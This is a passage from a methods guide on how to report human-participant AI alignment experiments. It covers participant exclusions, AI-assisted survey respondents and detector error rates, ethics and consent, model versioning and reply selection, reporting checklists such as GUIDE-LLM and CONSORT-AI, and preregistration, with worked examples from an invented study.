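The exclusions also differ by platform. Of 839 people who completed the study, the researchers removed ten for refusing consent or failing an attention check. The sample table contains all 205 people from Credamo, so all ten came from Prolific. Perhaps every Chinese participant passed, or Credamo had already removed those who failed. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and its limitations section doesn't mention the platforms. Recruiting a second German sample from a different platform would have given some idea of how much platforms matter.

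### Following participants through the study

The CONSORT flow diagram shows how many people the researchers assessed for eligibility, assigned to each group, followed up and analysed. It also shows how many were lost at each step and why, so readers can check that the numbers add up. Hegemann and colleagues would probably have noticed the mismatch in their second sample's numbers while drawing one.

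Alignment studies should count judgments as well as people, because a lab may drop a single comparison, say where a model failed to reply, and keep the participant. In the invented study, the 240 adults are those who remained after exclusions:

| Step | People | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the study | 380 | |
| Not eligible | −50 | |
| Declined to take part | −30 | |
| Enrolled | 300 | 3,000 |
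| Failed an attention check | −36 | −360 |
| Finished implausibly fast | −14 | −140 |
| Flagged as possible bots | −10 | −100 |
| Analysed | 240 | 2,400 |

Suppose the 60 excluded people chose B in 40% of their 600 comparisons, or 240 times. All 300 people would then have chosen B 1,560 times out of 3,000, which is 52% instead of 55%. B's lead over A would shrink from ten points to four, and it would disappear if the excluded people had chosen B only 30% of the time.

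The lab has these choices, so it should report the result both ways. If the 60 had left before choosing anything, the lab could report only the extremes, which are 44% if they would always have chosen A and 64% if they would always have chosen B.

A 40% share should also make the lab doubt its exclusion rules. When the replies' positions are randomised, people who click at random choose B about half the time, so a 40% share suggests that the rules removed people who really preferred A. Genuine participants do fail attention checks. In *Authenticity checks*, Gordon (2026) tested such checks at Prolific on people with the platform's highest approval ratings, and 14% failed.

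### Bots and participants who use AI

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help with their answers from AI agents that complete a whole survey. They also distinguish an agent that someone sends to a single survey from one that keeps its own account on a platform and takes part repeatedly, which is much harder to achieve. One co-author works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinctions are useful because each problem needs different evidence.

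Researchers have reached conflicting estimates of how many respondents are AI agents. Andrew Gordon of Prolific led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than those of AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested respondents on seven platforms, and between 6% and 41% failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

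According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the first study. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown in 2025 that an AI agent could pass survey checks, objected that outsiders couldn't test the company's detector. In the second study, people tested in person may have taken more care than people at home, so some of those who failed online could be careless humans. Still, both studies found large differences between platforms, which is reason enough for papers to name the platform they used.

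The best evidence on how often online participants use AI to answer studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their study submissions, made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer in 1.00% of the submissions. While 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once, 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate for this group could be higher, because most of the workers also used other chatbots, which the researchers couldn't see. But all 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they may be heavier users of AI than Prolific workers in general.

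Higher estimates of AI use usually come from other platforms, tasks or definitions. Xu and Malkin flagged people who repeatedly copied and pasted text or who admitted using AI. In the same five-minute survey, this flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but people do that for many reasons. Asking participants whether they used AI isn't reliable either. Nobody in Xu and Malkin's three Prolific groups admitted using it, not even the five people flagged for copying and pasting.

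Participants in alignment studies may use AI for more than essays. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 55% of assisted submissions included help with something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or preference, and 53% included help with a choice, rating or other fixed format. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions, so it would miss someone who asked a chatbot which of two replies to pick. In the invented study, if 1% of participants followed a chatbot that always picked B and the rest chose B 55% of the time, B's share would rise by less than half a point, which would hardly matter. If 10% followed the chatbot, B's share would rise to 59.5%.

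### Detectors and their errors

Gordon compared seven ways of detecting agents, using 125 people and 125 runs by five AI agents:

| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA score below 0.9 | 96% | 7% |
| Three visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Questions people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
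| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Paired questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% |

Prolific sells the check that performed best, and although that check wrongly flagged none of the 125 people tested, its false-positive rate could still be up to about 2.4%. The other rates may also be too favourable, because the people tested had the highest approval ratings and ordinary participants could fail more often. Video questions are another option. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video question, compared with only 17% of AI agents.

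When few participants use AI, even a low error rate can make many of a detector's flags wrong. Prolific reports that its separate check for AI-written answers wrongly flags 0.6% of honest participants. Among 10,000 submissions of which 100 are AI-assisted, it would flag about 59 honest ones, so at least 37% of its flags would be wrong. Prolific's figure of 98.7% correct flags must come from a test with a much higher share of AI answers.

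Papers should give each check's name, threshold, error rates and number of flags, and say what happened to the people flagged. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) is a good model. It reports that Prolific's check flagged no bots in the United States and two possible ones in Britain, that 15 Americans and one Briton had reCAPTCHA scores below 0.5, and that four people used a VPN, which hides a user's location. Because it states the threshold, readers can see that many agents would pass, since Gordon's agents scored 0.69 on average. Papers should also say whether participants were allowed to use AI, since some uses, such as translating a question, are legitimate.

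### Ethics review, consent and pay

*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) gives the fullest guidelines for AI researchers on these matters. Authors should name the body that reviewed the study's ethics and give its decision and reference number. They should say whether participants consented and knew that they were contributing to AI research. They should also report how they recruited participants, how long the study took on average and what it paid. McKee found that ethics review, consent and pay were each reported in only about a quarter or fewer of AI conference papers with human participants.

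The wording of a consent form matters, as well as whether participants consented. When Sehgal and colleagues asked workers for their Prolific records, the consent form said that the researchers might connect answers to "prior research records" but did not specifically mention the ChatGPT histories that the same workers had donated months earlier. Naming the histories might have put off the workers who had used AI most, but everyone would have known exactly what they were agreeing to. A university ethics board approved the study, and readers can judge the wording for themselves because the paper describes it.

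McKee advises against deceiving participants without a strong reason, and wants researchers to reveal any deception as soon as data collection ends. This is especially important for experiments on covert persuasion, such as the one by Teng and colleagues, because any change in participants' views may last beyond the session.

Papers should report pay together with the time people actually took. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a survey they expected to take five minutes, which is $15 an hour. The participants they didn't suspect of using AI took a median of 372 seconds on it, so the real rate was closer to $12. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including suspected AI users. Sehgal and colleagues criticise platforms for routinely letting such workers be paid. In the 60 cases where they could confirm that a study had banned AI and a payment decision was on record, the worker was always paid. But refusing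 payment because of a detector's flag would penalise honest people too, so it makes sense to pay flagged participants and exclude their data.

People who talk with a chatbot or rate its output may meet abusive language or bad advice. Under McKee's standard, the risk should be no greater than in daily life unless the researchers can justify it, and people who withdraw should still receive pay for the time they spent. High pay can pressure people into accepting risks they would otherwise refuse. Papers should describe the content, any warning, and whether participants could skip items. Withdrawals also affect the results, because the remaining ratings will understate how harmful people find the material if those most upset by it leave.

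### Whether annotators are research subjects

If annotators count as research subjects, they are entitled to these protections. The Association for Computational Linguistics distinguishes annotators from human subjects in its checklist for authors. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research in the United States, defines a subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. Someone who labels photographs of cats arguably provides information about the photographs, not about herself. The rule also covers work intended to produce generalisable knowledge, and companies can say that they collect labels to improve a product instead.

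McKee prefers a broader definition that includes anyone who contributes information to researchers, particularly in systematic research. He also argues that companies with missions such as making AI benefit humanity can't describe their research as mere product improvement. This argument isn't entirely convincing, because a broad mission doesn't make all of a company's label collection research. But alignment researchers don't need it, because a lab that publishes an annotator's choices as evidence of what people value is obtaining information about the annotator, so she seems to fit even the Common Rule's definition.

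Treating annotators as subjects requires an ethics review, which takes time and which many American researchers already find too bureaucratic. Some companies, including Google DeepMind, where McKee works, have set up their own review committees. McKee says reviewers should have no financial interest in the outcome, a difficult condition for a company's own staff to meet. A paper should therefore state whether the committee belongs to the developer. If nobody reviewed the study, the paper should say so and explain why.

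### Demographic detail and privacy

Readers need demographic details to judge whom a result applies to, but the same details can identify participants. McKee points out that making AI fairer to marginalised groups means collecting data from their members, which puts their privacy at risk. The risk is greatest in small teams. A table combining the age, gender and nationality of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors could have let them recognise one another. OpenAI ran a voluntary, anonymous survey and published only the totals. 19 contractors answered, so the figures describe fewer than half of the team.

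Large samples contain small groups too. Carroll and colleagues list one American and one Australian who preferred not to state their gender. That is harmless in a table, but an acquaintance might be able to find either person's record in a public file with everyone's ages and answers. Researchers can reduce the risk by reporting each trait separately, merging very small categories and removing platform account numbers from shared files. They can give more detailed data to other researchers who agree to keep it confidential.

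These steps don't help when the claim is about a small group, because merging that group with others would hide the people the result concerns. In that case, researchers should decide before recruiting how much detail they will publish, and tell participants on the consent form.

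## Describing the AI system and the procedure

To repeat the invented study, another lab would need to recruit 240 similar adults and know exactly what to show them. In clinical terms, the AI system is the intervention, the thing whose effects the study tests, and its name is rarely enough for someone else to recreate it. *Better reporting of interventions* (Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) cites an analysis of 137 non-drug interventions, only 39% of which were adequately described in publications. Asking study authors for more detail raised this to 59%. To improve such descriptions, Hoffmann and colleagues developed the 12-item TIDieR checklist (Template for Intervention Description and Replication).

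### What another lab needs to recreate the system

"ChatGPT" can refer to many models, and each can have several versions, which providers usually mark with a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A paper should give this full identifier and the dates of use, but few do. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, identified the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing. Only 14% of mentions of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, included an exact version. The choice of model can reverse a result, as in the experiment where participants preferred personalised replies from Claude Opus 5 but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

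How researchers access the model also matters, because a provider's website may add its own system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), safety filters or memory. Researchers can often avoid these additions by sending requests directly through the provider's programming interface, or API. Resellers may supply a different version of the model from the one they name.

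Researchers should also report the sampling settings, which govern how the model picks its words. The best known is temperature, and higher values make replies more varied. Replies can differ even at a temperature of zero. Users can't set the temperature for some models, such as GPT-5, and researchers using these models should report that the provider controlled it.

Tools and memory make a system harder to recreate. A model that searches the web will find different pages next month. If a lab runs every session from one account with memory switched on, information from one participant's conversation can affect the replies the next participant receives.

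A safety filter separate from the model may block the model's reply, and the participant then judges a refusal instead. The paper should describe any such filter and report how many refusals occurred and whether the lab showed them to participants, dropped them or tried again. These may be the very cases people disagree about, so dropping them can remove the most informative data.

Guidelines differ on how many prompts to publish. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) recommends prioritizing prompts central to a paper's claims. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends fuller disclosure, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. Fuller disclosure suits alignment experiments better, because a single line of a prompt, such as "respect the user's values", could produce the whole effect.

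### How the lab chose the replies

Some researchers let participants talk with a live model, and others generate replies in advance and show everyone the same text. Live replies show more of the model's range, but each participant judges something different. Fixed replies are easy to reuse, but the result depends on a small set of texts. In the invented study, all 2,400 comparisons use the same 20 replies, so the lab knows far more about those replies than about how A and B usually answer.

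Selecting replies can have a larger effect than any setting. Suppose models A and B are identical, but the lab generates one reply from A and four from B, then shows participants A's reply and the best of B's four. If the lab's taste matches the participants', the best of the five replies will be one of B's 80% of the time, so participants will choose B 80% of the time.

Picking the best of four from both models removes this advantage but still changes the claim. Suppose that A's replies are all equally good, while B's are better than A's 40% of the time and worse 60% of the time. With one reply each, B wins 40% of comparisons. With the best of four, B loses only when all four of its replies are worse, which happens 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so B wins 87%. The 87% is relevant only if the product includes a good judge to choose among B's replies, because a user normally gets a single reply,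 which beats A's 40% of the time.

A paper should state how many replies the lab generated for each prompt, who or what chose among them, and by what criterion. It should also say whether the chooser knew which model wrote each reply and whether anyone edited the text.

### Comparison, blinding and order

TIDieR says that the comparison condition should be described in as much detail as the intervention, and that "usual care" is not a sufficient description. "Baseline model" is not sufficient either. If the invented lab had spent weeks improving B's system prompt and given A a single line, B's lead might come from the prompt rather than the tuning. Researchers should report how often they revised each prompt and whether they had already seen results when they did so. They can rule out the latter by finalizing the prompts before data collection.

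If each participant uses only one system, the paper should explain how the lab generated the random assignments and kept staff from foreseeing them. When everyone judges both systems, as in the invented study, the lab instead randomises the order of the prompts and the position of the replies. Suppose B's reply had always come first, and participants had picked the first reply regardless of its content in one choice out of ten. B would then have won 55% of the choices, the share the lab found, even if the two models were equally good.

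Blinding means keeping people unaware of which system they are judging. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) found that 18 of 65 reports of medical AI trials gave no details of blinding. Hiding the models' names may not be enough, since a reply can include the model's name or have a recognisable style. A lab can test its blinding by asking participants at the end which model they think wrote each reply. It should also report whether the staff who excluded participants knew which model was which.

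When participants compare two models, reply length can sway those who are undecided. Forcing both models to write replies of the same length removes this influence, but then the lab is no longer testing the replies that users would get. The simplest solution is to publish the replies with their word counts, so that readers can check whether one model wins mainly when its replies are longer.

Instructions and practice items can also teach participants what to prefer. If a practice round marks the more cautious reply as correct, participants will probably choose cautious replies more often later. Papers should include the practice items, any feedback, and a screenshot of the task. The screenshot shows whether headings and bullet points displayed properly and whether participants had to scroll to read a long reply.

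### GUIDE-LLM

The most relevant checklist for describing the system is GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues present in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2026). It covers studies that use large language models (LLMs) as research tools, as objects of study or in conversation with participants.

The researchers used a Delphi process, in which experts give their opinions in rounds and the organisers revise the proposals in between. A core team of ten drafted 29 items, and 68 experts rated each from "strongly exclude" to "strongly include". The team deleted the item on environmental impact, the only one with a negative average rating, and merged six others into related items. In the second round, 80 experts voted on whether to include each of the remaining 22, and the 14 items with more than two-thirds support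 went into the checklist.

| GUIDE-LLM item | Votes to include | Use in an alignment experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and access date | 100% | For every model compared |
| Exact prompts | 98.8% | Including how the researchers revised them |
| Purpose of the LLM | 97.5% | Whether it wrote replies, talked with participants or scored answers |
| Settings and number of runs | 93.8% | Including any the provider fixed |
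| System-wide instructions | 87.5% | For both systems |
| Access route and context | 85.0% | Whether earlier messages stayed in the conversation |
| Human validation of outputs | 85.0% | Mainly when an LLM also labels or scores data |
| Code for LLM calls | 85.0% | With the program that displayed the replies |
| Customisation | 83.8% | Tuning, tools, web search and safety filters |
| Persistent memory | 78.8% | Whether anything carried over between sessions |
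| Processing of outputs | 77.5% | Selection, editing and failed replies |
| Personal data | 75.0% | Whether participants' words went to the provider |
| Degree of automation | 73.8% | Whether anyone checked replies before participants saw them |
| Funding and other ties | 72.5% | Especially when a developer tests its own model |

The GUIDE-LLM template mentions selection among several replies only in its explanatory notes, under the processing of outputs. Researchers who use the short version of the checklist could easily overlook it.

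Two items that fell short of the threshold matter for alignment experiments. Conversation transcripts received 53 of 80 votes (66.2%), one vote short of inclusion in the checklist. In the first round, half of the experts with an opinion had strongly supported an item on what researchers tell participants during and after the study. The team merged it into a broad ethics item, which received only 56.2%. Both are now optional. Some experts told the team they had voted against useful items because these didn't apply to every kind of study. An alignment lab whose participants talk with a chatbot should treat both as required.

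Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that the core team wrote all the candidate items and that co-authorship gave the experts an incentive to take part. Of the 80 experts, 68 worked in North America or Europe. This probably made little difference to the unanimous vote on model versions, but it leaves more doubt about items near the threshold. The checklist also covers only the LLM and has no items on the experiment around it, such as random assignment, blinding or the order of replies.

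### What CONSORT-AI and TIDieR add

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the 2010 version of CONSORT. Authors should state which version of the system they used and whether it changed during the trial. They should also explain how they acquired and selected the input data, which in an alignment experiment are the prompts. The invented lab should therefore say where its ten prompts came from and whether it had tried others, because the 55% would mean very little if it had discarded prompts on which B did badly.

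Authors also report any analysis of the system's errors, or explain why they didn't do one. An average can hide errors. If nine of B's replies were slightly better than A's and the tenth encouraged self-harm, B could still have the higher choice share.

Some of these items seem easy to neglect. Of the 65 trials that Martindale and colleagues reviewed, only 20% reported which version of the AI system they used, and 42% reported whether others can access the system or its code.

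CONSORT-AI leaves out systems that keep learning from new data, because no real examples in healthcare were known at the time. For AI systems that adapt to their users, researchers can use TIDieR's item on tailoring to describe what they adapted for each participant, why, when and how. For an assistant that uses a participant's stated values, this means reporting which values the assistant received and how they changed its instructions.

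TIDieR also separates the planned intervention from the one participants received. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot which way to argue, but a model may not follow its instructions. To check this, a lab can have people who don't know the instructions read a sample of conversations and report how often the chatbot did as planned. Hopewell and colleagues drew on recommendations from TIDieR's authors for the 2025 revision of CONSORT, but the full TIDieR template is still more useful for writing the description.

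### When a model changes or disappears

OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it has announced a retirement date, and the model keeps working until that date. Dated versions can be retired too, and one OpenAI *Deprecation notice* lists several for shutdown on 23 July 2026.

Of the papers in Dong and colleagues' audit that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3% had used at least one that was no longer available by June 2026. Most of these papers had also used others, and only about 7% had lost every such model. In biomedical research, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* that 42% of the model mentions they sampled were of models that had retired by publication or would do so within two years. Only 2.9% were of models that had already retired by publication, so other labs usually have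 some time to repeat a study, but often not much. For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), they had a month before the provider withdrew four of the eight model variants in the study.

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Researchers can check for this by sending the same few prompts several times at the start and end of data collection. A clear shift in the replies suggests the model changed, but the lack of one doesn't rule that out.

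Fixed replies preserve the most of the original experiment, because another lab can show the same texts to new people years later and test whether they make the same choices. They don't show how the model would have answered other prompts. Transcripts of live conversations let readers check what the system did and have new judges rate it, but they don't show what the model would have said if a participant had answered differently. They may also contain personal details that the lab has to remove.

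Researchers can keep running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, after the company behind it stops supporting it. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend archiving the weights with the paper, and Dong and colleagues want authors to record the numerical precision and software as well. If the original participants judge an open-weight model alongside the study's other models, later labs will have a comparison model they can still run. It can't replace a withdrawn model, though, because the two may behave quite differently.

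Dong and colleagues propose that authors report when a model will be retired and what they plan to do after that. Authors can release the outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or state that exact replication will be impossible. GUIDE-LLM has no equivalent of either item.

### Two descriptions of models A and B

An inadequate description of the invented study might read:

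> We compared a leading chatbot (A) with a version tuned on human values (B). Participants saw responses from both models in random order and chose the better one.

An adequate one, with every detail invented, could be:

> Model A is chat-3-2026-02-11 from provider P. Model B is the same version after we trained it further on statements by 600 other adults about what was important to them. We used both through P's API on 2 March 2026, with the system prompt in Appendix A, a temperature of 0.7, and no tools or memory. P's safety filter was on and blocked nothing. We wrote ten prompts about everyday dilemmas and discarded none. We generated one reply per model for each prompt and showed it unedited. A's replies averaged 142 words and B's 171. Participants knew that AI systems had written the replies, but not which system wrote each one. Our software randomised the order of the prompts and the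 position of the replies for each participant. After one practice item without feedback, participants answered "Which reply do you prefer?", with no option for a tie. They saw two of the prompts again later, with the positions randomised again. P will shut down this version on 15 January 2027, after which nobody can generate new replies from A or B. Our archive contains the prompts, all 20 replies, the code and screenshots of the task. We did not test an open-weight model.

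The second description shows that B's replies were a fifth longer than A's, so length could explain some of B's lead. It also shows that participants chose the reply they preferred, not the one that best fitted their values.

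## Preregistering the study

Readers of the fuller description of models A and B can't tell whether the lab settled on ten prompts and one reply per model before seeing any results, or tried other arrangements first and kept the one that favoured B. A preregistration is a time-stamped public plan of the hypotheses, sample and analysis, which researchers file before they collect or see the data. Readers can then compare what a lab planned to do with what it did.

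Nobody has to review an ordinary preregistration. For a registered report, researchers send the plan to a journal, and its reviewers can ask for changes before any data exist. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the results are. This prevents editors from favoring positive results, which they can still do with an ordinary preregistration. Review takes time, however, and in alignment research a provider may withdraw the model before the study starts. A lab can reduce that risk by generating the model's replies first and submitting them with the plan.

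### How much each template pins down

The shortest commonly used preregistration form comes from AsPredicted, a site run by the Wharton Credibility Lab. On the *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org*, researchers state whether they have collected any data, then describe the hypothesis, key outcome, conditions, analyses, exclusions and sample size. The site turns the answers into a time-stamped PDF, according to ZBW's *Three in One for Open Science* (2025). The PDF stays private until an author publishes it, after which nobody can change it. Because plans can stay private, a lab could in principle file two and publish only the one whose hypothesis the results supported.

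OSF, a free research repository, hosts several preregistration forms. On one, researchers state whether they have already collected or looked at data, and decide what else to describe. The main form, OSF Preregistration, has many more fields.

Clinical researchers write a longer document, the trial protocol. Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025) list 34 items that a protocol for a randomised trial should cover in *SPIRIT 2025 statement*. They developed the list together with CONSORT 2025, which covers the finished report.

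| | AsPredicted | OSF Preregistration | SPIRIT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The key variables and how researchers will measure them | All variables, and how researchers will combine them into scores | The measure, metric, method of aggregation and time point for each outcome |
| Sample size | The number or the rule that sets it, with no need for a reason | The number, a reason and a stopping rule | The calculation and all its assumptions |
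| Early looks at the data | Only as part of the sample-size rule | Only as part of the stopping rule | Any planned looks, who sees the results and who decides to stop |
| Exclusions and missing data | Exact exclusion rules, but no question about missing data | A field for each | Who enters each analysis, in which group, and how researchers treat missing data |

SPIRIT's requirements for outcomes are the most useful part for alignment researchers. Many preregistrations would accept "preference for B" as an outcome, but it doesn't specify whether the lab will count choices, prompts or people. SPIRIT requires the lab to specify this by stating its method of aggregation. None of the three has separate fields for prompts or for how a lab selects replies, so alignment researchers have to add these themselves. AsPredicted's questions with those additions are probably enough for a single-session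 study like the invented one.

### How flexible choices produce false findings

Researcher degrees of freedom are choices in design and analysis that researchers can make after seeing results. Suppose that A and B are equally good and the invented lab measures five outcomes, such as choice share, perceived alignment, trust, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again. It tests each at the 5% level, accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five tests correctly find nothing is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 22.6%. Answers from the same people are usually correlated, which lowers that figure, but it stays above 5% unless the correlation is perfect. Readers can allow for this if the lab reports all five outcomes, but not if it reports only the one that showed a difference.

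Outcome switching means replacing the planned main outcome after seeing the results. For example, a lab might plan to ask which reply better fits a participant's values, find no difference, and then present a question about general preference as the main one.

Optional stopping means checking the data as they come in and ending collection once the result looks right. If the lab tested for a difference after every 48 participants and stopped at the first significant one, its chance of a false positive over five tests would be about 14%. Early tests are legitimate when researchers plan them and set a stricter significance threshold for each.

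Honest researchers can make these errors too. A researcher may run only one analysis but choose it after looking at the data, and different data would have led to a different choice. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

### Choices peculiar to alignment studies

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, catalogues 31 such choices in experiments where language models replace human participants. To show the effect of these choices, Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just been shown, a bias known as anchoring. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the results varied from a reversed effect to one well above the human range. That spread somewhat overstates the problem, because each combination used only one of five questions, while an ordinary study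 would average over several.

Most of the catalogue also applies to studies of people, because a model writes the replies that participants judge. Labs can adjust the model version, temperature, memory and system prompt until the results look right, and they can decide late how to handle refusals. The entries on analysis and reporting originally came from research on people. The entries on how many AI agents interact and how the lab batches its requests rarely matter when participants are human. The catalogue doesn't cover recruitment, attention checks or how participants understand a question.

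| Choice | How it can tilt the result | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trying several versions of B and reporting the best | The exact versions, and any others the lab tried |
| Prompt set | Dropping prompts on which B does badly | The full text, and a rule for replacing a prompt |
| Reply selection | Picking B's most appealing replies | How many replies to generate, who chooses and by what criterion |
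| Exclusion rule | Setting a time limit after seeing who chose A | Every threshold, and a promise to report the result without exclusions |
| Wording of the value question | Asking about values and about preference, then reporting whichever favours B | The exact wording, and which question is the main one |
| Aggregation of disagreement | Counting choices, prompts or people, whichever suits B | The formula, including how to treat ties |
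| Redesign after a pilot | Changing the task until B wins | The pilot's results, and what would justify a change |

Researchers can easily forget to preregister how they will aggregate results across prompts. Suppose participants choose B in 40% of comparisons on each of six prompts in the invented study and in 77.5% on each of the other four. B's overall share is 55%, but participants choose A more often on six of the ten prompts. Both summaries are correct, so a lab that hasn't committed to one in advance can publish whichever it prefers.

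Vaccaro argues that AI experiments need preregistration more than studies of people do. Another run with an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies, while recruitment, pay and ethics review limit how often a lab can repeat a human study. Alignment experiments with human subjects fall in between, because they combine expensive participants with model replies that cost little to generate. A lab can generate hundreds of replies, have another model score them and keep the best before it recruits anyone. If it preregisters only after that, readers won't learn about the search. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Alignment researchers probably need this part of the template most.

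A preregistered study can still mislead if the lab used a pilot to choose its prompts. Suppose a lab compares models A and B on 20 prompts, and people favour B by 60% to 40% on half of them and A by the same margin on the rest. The lab preregisters only the ten prompts on which B did best and gets about 60% for B from new participants. It has followed its plan exactly, and the result would replicate, but the models were level on the full set. Vaccaro suggests that researchers who need a pilot write down beforehand what they will change and when. The lab in this example could decide to replace any prompt on which more than 90% of pilot participants choose the same reply, whichever model wrote it, with the next one on a reserve list.

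### Reporting a deviation

Preregistered plans can go wrong for ordinary reasons, and a good report lets readers judge how much this affects the results. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) preregistered all four studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In the second study, participants said whether they would prefer to discuss an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot, and the researchers' software then assigned them to one or the other. Each participant assigned to a person needed a listener, who was also a participant but wasn't counted in the main analysis.

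Partway through recruitment, the chatbot group had 269 people and the human group only 215 sharers. The researchers sent the next 100 recruits to the human condition, which brought its sharers to 265. They then switched random assignment back on for the last 50 recruits but didn't reset the software's counters, so the software counted nobody in the chatbot condition and sent all 50 there. To restore the planned balance, the researchers recruited 34 more people for the human condition and randomly discarded 34 of the 50 misassigned recruits.

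This is a good model for reporting a deviation because it gives the cause, the numbers at each step and the remedy. It also gives enough detail for readers to catch a slip. The paper reports the first imbalance at 600 participants, but 269 individuals plus 215 pairs totals 699 people, and the later batches bring the total to the planned 850 only if they started from 700.

The detail also shows that, although the remedy restored the balance between the groups, about 150 of the 851 participants were in their condition because of when they joined. An analysis of the first 700 would help to show whether that matters, although even among them the software moved people to the chatbot if it found no partner within three minutes. The main text reports neither that analysis nor one that includes the 34 discarded people. Shi and colleagues did repeat the design with another chatbot in their third study,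 and they report no such error there.

The researchers also disclose that they formed the third study's preregistered hypotheses partly from the second study's results, and that the main results test those hypotheses on data from both studies combined. Data used to form a hypothesis can't test it independently, so the third study's separate results, in the supplement, are better evidence.

When a study departs from its preregistered exclusion rule, the paper should report the results under both the planned and the actual exclusions. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes et al., 2021) quotes a study that dropped eight participants under its preregistered rule and four more who hadn't followed the instructions. The study kept the two groups separate and reported that including the four changed none of the results. If researchers see during data collection that a plan has to change, many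 platforms let them file an amendment and keep the earlier version, according to FORRT, a network that teaches open research methods. The amendment should state whether they had already seen any results.

PCI Psychology, a peer-review community, has a checklist for the final paper. In the copy attached to *What is a Musical Scale?* (2026), authors confirm that they marked which parts they preregistered, reported every preregistered analysis and disclosed all deviations from the preregistration.

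### Whether preregistration reduces false findings

In the best-matched comparison, preregistered studies reported positive results about as often as other studies, though they should report fewer if preregistration stops researchers from fishing for them. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (a correlation of 0.29 against 0.36), but that difference could be due to chance. Vaccaro cites this paper as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but the paper doesn't support that.

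The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit either, since its 99% confidence interval for the positive rate in preregistered studies runs from about 55% to 79%. The researchers also counted results differently in the two groups, because papers without a preregistration rarely make clear which results were tests of a hypothesis. The groups differed more clearly in planning. More preregistered studies included a power analysis, which estimates how large a sample a study needs (55% against 23%), and their median sample was larger (216 people against 116). But careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, so preregistration itself may not have caused these differences.

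Registered reports look much better than studies with an unreviewed preregistration. In an earlier study that van den Akker and colleagues describe, 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. The 96% may be inflated because it includes partial support, and the gap also reflects journals' preference for positive results. Still, the gap is far larger than any difference between ordinary papers and studies with an unreviewed preregistration.

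Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found significant results in 16% of preregistered studies of psychic phenomena and 46.6% of those that weren't preregistered. If psychic powers don't exist, all these results are false positives, and a single fair test per study would produce about 5%. Preregistration seems to have removed much of the excess but not all of it, although the comparison studies had all been published in journals, which favor positive results. The difference is smaller in other fields. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* found a significant effect in 81% of preregistered studies and 97% of the rest, but only 26 studies were preregistered. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, on sports science, found a difference too small to matter.

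Vague plans are one likely reason for these weak results. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics journals in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* Many preregistrations had no analysis plan, or one too loose to constrain the analysis. Preregistered studies as a whole looked no different from others, according to the working-paper version, but those with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer signs of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result).

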